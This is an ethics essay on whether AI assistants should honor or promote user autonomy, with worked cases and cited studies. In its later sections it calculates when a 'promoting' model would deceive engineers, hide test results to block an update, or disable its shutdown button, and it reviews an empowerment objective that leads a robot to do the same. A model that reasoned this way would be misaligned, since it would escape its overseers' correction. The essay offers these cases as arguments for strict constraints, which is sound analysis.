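Students may accept hints more readily when a teacher sets the rule. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes. They randomly assigned classes to start using AI tools designed by their own instructors either immediately or a term later. Most instructors made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, roughly a third of the usual spread between students, and course evaluations didn't detectably change. The trial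 can't show which feature of the tools helped. But an honoring assistant could also follow an instructor's rule, as long as it tells Lena that it gives only hints, because instructors may decide how their course's tools work.

Outside a course, the promoting policy can be insulting. Suppose a fifty-year-old carpenter asks what 7/8 of an inch minus 1/2 an inch is, and the assistant asks him how he would find a common denominator. He might benefit from the practice, but he asked for a measurement, and the assistant is treating him as a pupil. This is the main drawback of promoting autonomy in everyday requests, and taking lost trust into account prevents it only when the user would object or leave.

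### Handing over a week's planning

Joan has a job and two children, and she asks an assistant to plan all her weeks from now on. An assistant that honors her autonomy agrees, because delegating the planning is a way of exercising her authority over her time, just as a patient may let her brother decide about an operation. But the assistant has to plan the week she wants, so it needs to ask what matters to her and let her change her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that a user who decides whether to use an AI's output doesn't necessarily control the action the AI carries out. If Joan said in March that Fridays were for visiting her mother and says in June that they aren't, the assistant should stop booking the visits. Letting her approve the finished plan isn't enough if the assistant keeps basing it on the old instruction.

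A promoting assistant might give some of the planning back to her so that she doesn't lose the skill. Research on adults at work gives some reason for concern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the study randomly assigned AI use among 52 developers, and those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest afterwards. Anthropic reports that the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the final quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent.

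Those developers were learning something new, but experienced people may lose skills too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who look for adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel. When working without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies (226 of 795) in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The study wasn't randomized, so differences in patients or season may explain the drop. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like those of Liu and colleagues and of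 Shen and Tamkin don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

Even if Joan does get worse at planning, a promoter should weigh that against what she gains. Suppose planning takes her two hours a week, so delegating it frees 104 hours a year for things she cares about. If she has a 10 percent chance each year of losing the assistant and would then need 40 hours to get back into practice, her expected loss is 0.1 × 40 = 4 hours a year. The promoter should therefore do her planning, even before counting the trust that refusing would lose. A promoter has more reason to resist if Joan is losing touch with what she wants to do with her weeks. But an honoring assistant asks her about that anyway, because it can't plan her week without knowing.

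The two assistants differ more over who decides how much help Joan gets. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (2026) argues that constant deference can overburden people when they are tired or vulnerable, while constant direction can erode their autonomy. It recommends that the assistant adjust how much it guides a user as her capacities and goals change. An honoring assistant could do this by asking Joan, say every few months, whether she wants to take back any of the work it does for her. A promoting assistant could leave Wednesdays blank without asking her and call the plan finished.

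*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational assistants should be fiduciaries, which, like trustees, must put the interests of the people they serve first. It acknowledges that such an assistant may sometimes depart from what the user says she wants, but presents it as an adviser meant to preserve her agency. An honorer can accept such an adviser. But if the assistant disobeys Joan for her own good, it becomes the kind of trustee Shiffrin objects to.

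Honoring Joan's choices also has a drawback. If she always declines to take back any of the planning, the assistant will keep planning her weeks while her skill fades, and it will not make her practice even if she would later be glad it had.

### A user who wants no more alternatives

One of the imaginary users in HumanAgencyBench buys only hexagonal furniture. He has a small apartment and a budget of $12,000. The only full hexagonal set costs $18,700, takes three months to arrive and requires a loan. A good conventional set costs $8,500 and could arrive this week. Suppose he has heard about the conventional set, chooses the hexagonal one, and asks the assistant to stop suggesting alternatives.

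An honoring assistant stops urging the user to reconsider, just as parents should stop urging their middle-aged daughter to eat broccoli. It can still report facts that change what he has agreed to. He authorized a purchase at $18,700, so if the price rises to $21,000 before the assistant places the order, it has to tell him. Many assistants don't reliably leave such a choice alone. The benchmark subtracts points for pressuring a user to give up his value and for raising counterarguments he didn't ask for, and the 25 models averaged 42.1 percent on these tests.

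A promoting assistant has a reason to mention the conventional set again, because a loan would limit what he can do next year. But he already knows about it, so another reminder might be worth only 0.2 units. If annoying him would again do 5 units of harm, the promoter should speak only if the chance of annoying him is below 0.2 / 5.2, or about 4 percent. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize language models for users' well-being, warns that heavy-handed guidance can provoke "reactance", the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom. A promoter that takes this risk seriously will usually stop too.

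This agreement depends on the user noticing. The assistant could obey him in words but put the conventional set at the top of every list it shows him. If he never finds out, the assistant keeps his trust, and a promoter may think the ordering harmless. Any list needs some order, so an honorer can't object to the order itself, but she can object if the assistant chose it to get around his instruction, because that still overrules him.

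### A contract with no way out

Elif, a potter, wants help drafting a contract that gives a gallery the exclusive right to sell her work for fifteen years. The gallery would pay her a monthly salary, and she couldn't leave early. An assistant that honors her autonomy makes sure she understands this restriction, because she can't authorize terms she doesn't understand. It can suggest that she ask for a right to leave after five years. If she still wants the contract as it stands, the assistant drafts it.

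A promoting assistant compares Elif's future with and without the contract, much as in the ten-year calculation. Suppose her day job leaves her little time for pottery, so if she didn't sign, she would score 0.6 a year for running her own life. With the salary, she would score 0.8 a year for five years, then 0.4 a year for ten years as she outgrew the gallery.

| Choice | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
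| No contract | 15 × 0.6 | 9 |
| Contract without an exit | 5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4 | 8 |
| Contract that she leaves after five years | 5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 | 10 |

The promoter wants Elif to get the exit clause, or else not to sign. But if the assistant refuses to draft the contract, she can find a template or a lawyer. If there is a 90 percent chance that she would sign the same contract anyway, refusing is worth 0.1 × (9 − 8) = 0.1. If the assistant's help gives her a 30 percent chance of getting the exit clause, helping is worth 0.3 × (10 − 8) = 0.6. So the promoter drafts the contract too.

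The two readings still differ on how hard an assistant should press. An honoring assistant has no reason to keep raising the exit clause after Elif has understood it and turned it down, but a promoting assistant should keep raising it as long as the likely gain exceeds the likely loss of trust. A promoting assistant even has some reason to slip the clause into the middle of a long draft if neither Elif nor the gallery would notice it before signing. An honoring assistant would never do this, because it would deceive both of them.

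Some users want a commitment because they don't trust themselves. Suppose a gambler asks the assistant to block betting sites for a year and to ignore him if he later begs for access. Both assistants set up the block. When he begs, the honoring assistant can keep the block in place because he asked for that in advance. The promoting assistant would also keep it if lifting it would probably cost him his savings. But this gives the promoting assistant the same reason to block a gambler who never asked, which the honoring assistant doesn't have.

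### A slanted statement that would free the user

Grace tells an assistant that her partner keeps her bank card, reads her messages and discourages her friends from visiting. She asks whether she should stay with him. Suppose she would be more likely to leave if the assistant told her that men like him never change. The assistant has no evidence that they never change, but it has good reason to think that leaving would give her back control of her life.

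An honoring assistant doesn't make this claim, because it would mislead her about a decision that is hers. It can still answer her directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) lists "This is ultimately your decision to make" among replies that preserve autonomy. The statement is true, but it would be a poor answer on its own. Grace asked for an opinion, so the assistant can say that her partner's behavior is controlling and that, from what she has described, it thinks she would be better off leaving. It can also tell her how to reach a domestic abuse charity and how to open an account that he can't see.

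In its test of deferring decisions, HumanAgencyBench deducts eight points from an assistant for making the decision or strongly pushing one choice, but only four for steering the user with biased framing or leading statements. Someone who reads respect as honoring autonomy would question that weighting. If Grace has asked for a recommendation, an open one leaves her free to judge the reasons for it. Biased framing works partly because she doesn't notice it, so it leaves her less control over the decision.

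The promoter's answer depends on how much a slanted reply raises Grace's chance of leaving. Suppose the chance is 30 percent after an honest reply and 40 percent after a slanted one, and that leaving is worth 50 units. The slant then adds 0.1 × 50 = 5 units. If there is a 20 percent chance that she will discover the slant and lose trust worth 20 units, the expected loss is 4 units, so the promoter should use the slant. Discovery might harm Grace more than this, since her partner may have told her that nobody else is honest with her. If she would lose 30 units, the expected loss is 6, and the promoter should be honest. But if the slant raised her chance of leaving to 60 percent, it would add 15 units, and the promoter should use it even if discovery meant a loss of 30 units.

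Much more is at stake for Grace than for Lena, so the prospect of losing her trust doesn't close the gap between the two readings as it usually does with Lena. A promoter who commits to a rule in advance might build an assistant that never slants anything, but would regret the rule in this case if it allowed no exceptions. A promoter could also claim that Grace's choice to stay isn't voluntary, since her partner controls what she hears. An honorer can agree that this matters and treat it as a reason to tell her more of the truth, and perhaps to raise the subject unasked. But her choice would be no more her own if the assistant also controlled what she believes.

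*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026) describes an assistant that shows how developers might put the promoting rule into software. The assistant generates several candidate replies and ranks them with a formula that rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy and penalizes dependency and coercion. On the paper's own measure, it scored 0.25 higher than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, so the formula could in principle choose a coercive reply. An honoring design would discard coercive and deceptive candidates before ranking the rest.

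### A manipulative message to someone else

Hugo wants to borrow money from his sister and asks the assistant for a message that will make her feel so guilty about their late mother that she can't refuse. An assistant that honors autonomy declines and offers to help him explain honestly why he needs the money. Declining doesn't overrule a choice that is Hugo's to make, because he may decide what to ask for but not how his sister spends her money.

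Hugo is asking the assistant to work out which memories will hurt his sister most and how to use them. The assistant would therefore be designing the manipulation, unlike a spell-checker, which would only correct his spelling. Hugo would send the message and share the blame.

A promoting assistant usually declines as well, because the sister would lose more control over her decision than Hugo would gain over his life. But it may decide differently from an honoring assistant if it also counts the trust it would lose by refusing. If Hugo will get the message from another chatbot anyway, refusing doesn't protect his sister, and it annoys him. The promoting assistant might then write a milder version to keep some influence over him. An honoring assistant can offer an honest message for the same purpose, but it can't write a manipulative one, even a milder version.

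The two readings also differ when manipulating someone would free them. Suppose Hugo's sister has joined a sect that controls her money and her friendships, and a message exploiting her guilt about their mother would probably bring her home. A promoting assistant has a strong reason to write it. An honoring assistant would help Hugo write to her about what he has seen and how much he misses her. That message might also make her feel guilty, but it would give her true reasons to consider for herself.

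### Acting unasked for a third person

Paul has given an assistant access to his household's accounts so it can do the bookkeeping. The records show that he has blocked his wife Irene's bank card, redirected her wages to his own account and canceled her evening classes. The assistant could unblock the card or secretly send Irene the records, though neither she nor Paul has asked it to.

An honoring assistant won't help Paul control Irene. If he asks it to cancel another of her classes, it refuses and tells him why. Paul can't complain that this overrules him, since Irene's classes aren't his to cancel. He could complain if the assistant secretly used his access for another purpose, because he gave it for bookkeeping and would believe the assistant was doing only that. Irene could object to secret help too, because she may already have a plan to leave next month, and Paul may become suspicious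 if her card suddenly starts working. If she asked the assistant what had happened to her wages, it couldn't lie to her, although it might have to consider whether Paul would see the answer.

The records could also mislead the assistant. Irene may have a gambling problem and may have asked Paul to take over her money, in which case he is doing what Odysseus's sailors did. The accounts would look the same. Let r be the probability that Paul is controlling her against her will. Suppose that acting would give Irene 30 units if he is, and cost her 20 if she asked for the arrangement. Suppose that either way Paul stops trusting the assistant, at a cost of 10 units. The expected gain is:

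30r − 20(1 − r) − 10 = 50r − 30

A promoting assistant should act if r is greater than 60 percent. The threshold would be 40 percent without the lost trust, so counting that loss makes the promoter more cautious but doesn't make it agree with the honorer. At r = 95 percent, acting would be worth 17.5 units, and a promoter would need to find some further harm to justify holding back. One candidate is the effect on other users if people learn that the assistant acts this way.

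An honoring assistant would still not act in secret at 95 percent, unless its constraint had a threshold and the danger to Irene passed it, for example if the records suggested that Paul was about to kill her. Otherwise, it can tell Paul that it will no longer manage the accounts while he keeps Irene's wages from her. This violates nobody's autonomy, but it may do little for Irene. The assistant has to accept that she might stay under Paul's control for years when a promoting assistant could have freed her.

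## How the two readings apply to an assistant with millions of users

The assistant that plans Joan's weeks also talks to many other people. In September 2026, OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week and the assistant manipulated the user in one conversation in 10,000, it would manipulate 120,000 people a week, or more than six million a year. A doctor with the same rate and a hundred consultations a week would manipulate about one patient every two years.

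### Who the agent is

Someone who honors autonomy has to know which violations of it are her own. For an AI assistant, the agent responsible for a violation could be a single conversation, the model (the trained system, which runs as many copies at once) or the developer.

If we treat each conversation as a separate agent, it is in much the same position as a doctor with one patient, and most people would probably accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation for the sake of good advice. But if the agent is the model or the developer, which serves millions of users, some violation is practically certain every week. The only way it could obey an absolute constraint that covered accidental violations would be to talk to nobody.

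The claim account instead concerns the risk to each person. Someone who has one conversation a week faces about a 0.5 percent chance of being manipulated in a year. That risk is the same whichever agent we choose, and if the developer tells her about it, she can decide whether to accept it.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude describes decisions about how to reply as "more like *policies* than individual choices", because many people with different aims send similar messages. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and look for the best reply to the whole group. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, most are curious or worried about safety, so Claude should probably answer. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would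 misuse its help.

Thinking in policies makes a promoter more honest in one respect. Suppose Grace has a 20 percent chance of discovering that the assistant slanted its answer to get her to leave her partner. If the assistant does the same with twenty people in her position, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds out is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. An assistant with millions of users can hardly keep a habit of deception secret, and one discovery could lead people it never deceived to stop trusting it.

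The choice of agent also affects whose violations an assistant may try to prevent. Suppose one copy learns that a faulty update is making five other copies deceive their users, and it can stop them only by deceiving an engineer. If the agent is the single conversation, the five deceptions belong to other agents. If the agent is the model, all six would be its own, and it should deceive the engineer if it wants to keep its own total low. On the claim account, deceiving the engineer is wrong in both cases, as it was when Nadia had mailed the five lies herself, because the engineer can object to being deceived no matter which copy misled the other users.

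### A developer that minimizes its own system's violations

Suppose a developer can choose between two training methods. Method A produces an assistant that manipulates someone in one conversation in 10,000, and method B halves that rate. If the developer picks B because it leads to the fewest violations, it is minimizing a total, as a promoter would. But a promoter would count everyone's violations. Suppose method A also makes the assistant more appealing, so that it would attract 200 million people from a rival whose assistant manipulates someone in one conversation in 1,000. The weekly numbers would be:

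| | By the developer's own assistant | By the rival, among those 200 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 140,000 | 0 | 140,000 |
| Method B | 60,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |

A promoter would choose A, so a developer that chooses B isn't promoting autonomy. Its choice is closer to the version of honoring that Pettit applies to an agent's conduct over time. A stricter honorer can choose B too, because nobody is deceived when the engineers pick a training method. The engineers are like a doctor who takes a course in explaining risks so that she misleads fewer patients by accident.

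Suppose the developer could halve the rate again, from 60,000 violations a week to 30,000, by secretly giving 10,000 users a manipulative version and studying what happens. If it only wanted to keep its own count low, it would run the test, because the lower rate would make up for the 10,000 violations within three days. To honor users' autonomy, it would instead look for volunteers and tell them what the study involves, even if that took longer.

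### What researchers have found in real conversations

The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and real rates depend on what we count. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, reports on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. The researchers classified the conversations with software designed to protect users' privacy. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment.

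The most common severe kind was distortion of reality, as when the assistant confirms a delusion or presents made-up information as fact. It occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. By the paper's calculation, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. About one conversation in 2,100 showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief.

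These numbers are rough. The researchers expect other companies' assistants to have different rates. They saw only single conversations, so they would usually miss a user who regretted something a week later. The software that rated the conversations also makes mistakes, although more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

The study's categories don't exactly match either reading of respect for autonomy. Some assistants replied with words like "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. An assistant that honors autonomy could not write this, because it would mislead users about their own lives. Other users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them and came back for the next one. Someone who honors autonomy may find no violation here, because these users got what they asked for,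 but someone who promotes it would worry about their dependence. The paper doesn't treat deference as bad in itself, but some users later regretted sending the messages and wrote things like "it wasn't me." An assistant that honors autonomy could reduce such regrets by asking whether a draft says what the user means.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers tested a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering ones much. So a developer can't rely on users' approval to reveal where its assistant violates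 their autonomy.

### Why a promoter would seek influence

An assistant that promotes autonomy can do more good if more people use it and take its advice, and if nobody replaces it with a system that promotes autonomy less. It therefore has reason to gain influence, persuade people, and oppose any correction that it expects to reduce autonomy. Honoring autonomy provides none of these reasons, because an assistant that has no users or is switched off violates nobody's autonomy. An assistant that honors autonomy might have other goals that give it a reason to seek influence, but it must not pursue them by deceiving or coercing people.

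An assistant could realistically gain influence through persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

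The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It used about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to messages of human length and speed, it used about 12 and did no better than the debaters did after extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

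A promoter could conclude from the study that it should talk to people often, which is easy for an assistant that they consult every week. An honorer would ask when argument becomes manipulation, because someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check most of them. An honoring assistant would make only claims that it has good reason to believe. It might also slow down so that the user could judge them, even though that would make it less persuasive.

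The developer has influence even if each user decides what to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a dispute use the same AI, the company that controls it could tilt the outcome by choosing which positions the AI will defend. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Someone trying to promote autonomy therefore couldn't assume that every persuasive system reduces people's control over their lives.

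The most serious case is a developer's correction of the model. Suppose a developer plans an update, and the model expects it to double the number of people the model manipulates, from 120,000 a week to 240,000. The model could prevent the update by hiding test results from three engineers. If it promotes autonomy, it weighs violating the autonomy of three people against preventing 120,000 violations a week. Even if it thought the update had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of this effect, it would expect to prevent 120 violations a week.

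Honoring doesn't automatically avoid this conclusion. If an honoring assistant would lie to prevent at least ten lies, or even a thousand, it should deceive the engineers once it is confident that the update would cause that many. A doctor might reach such a threshold once in her career, but a system with a billion users could reach it almost every time its developer changes it. An honoring assistant of this size therefore needs an absolute or nearly absolute constraint against deceiving the people who oversee it.

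A promoter has a reason of its own to accept correction, which is that it may be wrong. If its judgment is faulty, every copy shares the fault, and correction may be the only way to repair it. Let p be the probability that the model is right about the update. If it is right, resisting prevents 120,000 violations a week. Suppose that if it is wrong, the update would have prevented two million. The model should resist only if:

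120,000p > 2,000,000(1 − p)

This is true when p is greater than about 94 percent. But p is the model's own estimate, and a model with faulty judgment may put it at 99 percent. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people have a similar worry about Anthropic's approach. They think that training a model to have long-term goals makes it more likely to conclude that it must subvert human oversight "for the greater good", and that a model trained only to follow the day's instructions would be safer. This is an opinion about how training works, not a finding, but the arithmetic shows why a model that promotes autonomy might conclude that it must subvert oversight.

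### Losses that no single act causes

The honorer's main difficulty is that people can lose control over their lives without anyone violating their autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who values a forest but, short of time, asks an AI to draft her public comment on a plan to clear it. Suppose 20,000 residents do the same, and 11,000 of them oppose the plan. The drafts are slightly milder than what the residents would have written, so officials count one in ten of the opponents as supporters, for a total of 9,900 against and 10,100 in favor. Each opponent read and approved her comment, but together they lost a decision they would otherwise have won.

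The choice of agent matters here too, because a developer that compares thousands of drafts can see a pattern that no one could detect from a single conversation. In each conversation, the mildness is too slight to count as manipulation. But if the developer knows about the tilt and leaves it in place, it is steering 1,100 people, so a developer that honors autonomy has a reason to look for tilts and remove them.

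Other losses may involve no tilt. In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that increasingly capable AI systems will outcompete people in the economy, in culture and in other parts of society. Social systems like these now depend on people, who can therefore influence them. As people become less central, they will be less able to keep social systems in line with human values, and may eventually lose power over them. *Who's in Charge?* adds an earlier stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work doesn't reflect the values of their human members, important work may drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

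Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that this could happen even if AI systems acted in humanity's best interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them in her own interest. People would hand over more and more decisions because an AI made them better, and would gradually lose the skills they needed to take them back. Krook assumes both that no reward can make up for lost autonomy and that it will become illogical for people to make their own decisions and get worse results. These assumptions are hard to combine, because if no reward is enough, it is logical to accept worse results in order to keep deciding. The argument is more plausible if people give up autonomy a little at a time, each time because the decision seems less important to them than the better result.

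Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing autonomy, though. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, and *Who's in Charge?* argues that they are no less empowered for using GPS. The loss matters when people need the skill to understand their situation or act on their own values.

Honoring helps most when someone gives an order that others could refuse. Anthropic notes that people who wanted to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of these "many hands". If a plot needs 10,000 clerks and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, about 500 will refuse. If copies of one model do the clerks' work, probably all of them will refuse or none will, so a model that reliably refuses could stop the plot. Gradual disempowerment may happen without a plot or an order to refuse, through millions of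 people like Joan who each have a good reason to delegate.

A developer that honors autonomy can still try to slow such losses by permissible means, such as publishing what its assistant does across all conversations and supporting laws that let citizens decide where to keep people in charge. But honoring autonomy doesn't itself require either step. A developer that takes them also wants more autonomy in the world, so it is promoting autonomy within the limits that honoring sets.

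### An objective built on human power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a quantity that an AI system could try to increase. Their system, which they call a robot, has a model of how the world changes and how people with a given goal act. In four steps, it measures what people *could* bring about, without trying to learn what they actually want.

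The first step gives a person a score C for each possible goal. C is 1 if she has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is the expected value of C at the next moment, multiplied by a number slightly below 1, so that she scores less for goals that take longer to reach. The second step combines these scores into her individual power:

I = log₂ Σ Cᶻ

The sum runs over a person's possible goals. The exponent z is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If we use that value and ignore delays, a woman who is certain to attain whichever of four goals she chooses has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Two goals she is certain to attain would give her 1 bit, which is more than she gets from four goals with a 50% chance of success.

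The third step combines everyone's power at one time:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 1 and two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, P is about −0.09, although the bits still add up to four. The last step combines present and future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ dᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The sum runs over future times t, and the discount d gives later times less weight. A larger η puts more weight on avoiding periods when people have little power, and a larger ρ makes the robot avoid gambles. The robot favors actions that lead to a high L but doesn't always choose the one with the highest, because L almost certainly leaves out something important about power, and fully maximizing it could sacrifice what is missing.

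Heitzig and Potham derive most of these forms from conditions that a good measure should meet. A person's power must not depend on *which* goals she can reach, so the measure doesn't rank gardening above prayer, much as Colburn wants a state not to rank them. Adding a goal that she can't reach must not change her power. Everyone must count equally, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total. Some losses to one person must be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. These conditions don't fix parameters such as ξ. For the discounting in the first step, Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest formula that fits.

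The value of ξ matters a lot in a large population. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people can make up for one person's loss of her only bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. If ξ is 3, she is safe from gains to seven people, but not from gains to eight people who each rise above 2 bits. To protect her from gains to 1.2 billion people, ξ would have to be about 30. Even then, the formula protects how much power she has, not her standing to decide. If Nadia tricks Omar out of his house but he still has many options, the formula may record only a small loss.

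Heitzig and Potham work out what the robot would do in several simplified situations. It would limit how many options it offers, since people make more mistakes with long menus. It would ask for confirmation before an irreversible act. In one example, where people give a wrong command 10 percent of the time, it would ask once and then obey. It would also make binding commitments about its behavior, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

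Some of its other behavior is less reassuring. In most versions of one example, the robot disables a button that would destroy it, because it expects that people would then lose its help permanently. It usually leaves a pause button working, but not if people would lose too much power while it was paused. The example involves only one person, but it suggests that the more people depended on the robot, the more reason it would have to disable the pause button. Heitzig and Potham also expect, without a formal analysis, that the robot might mislead people about one another's behavior when true beliefs would leave them all with less power, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. They aren't sure that this behavior is undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when they increased human power as L measures it.

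Heitzig and Potham suggest some remedies. The robot could lose points when people's beliefs about one another are wrong, which would discourage it from misleading them. A developer could also make the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it. So far these are predictions about toy models, and they leave tests in larger settings to later work.

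Anthropic states in its constitution that Claude's hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, restrict only Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. Under this rule, Claude should not undermine human oversight even to prevent a more dangerous attack by someone else.

A developer could also use L as a limit, and Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that it never fall below its starting value. This differs from honoring autonomy because L can fall through anyone's conduct, not just the robot's. A robot under this requirement might have to stop two people from making a contract that reduced their options. To honor autonomy, a developer would have to rule out deception, coercion and interference with oversight first, and use L only to rank the remaining actions. The robot could then notice some of the slow losses that no single act causes,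 and warn people about them. It would also have to leave its destroy button working, even if it calculated that destroying it would leave people with less power.
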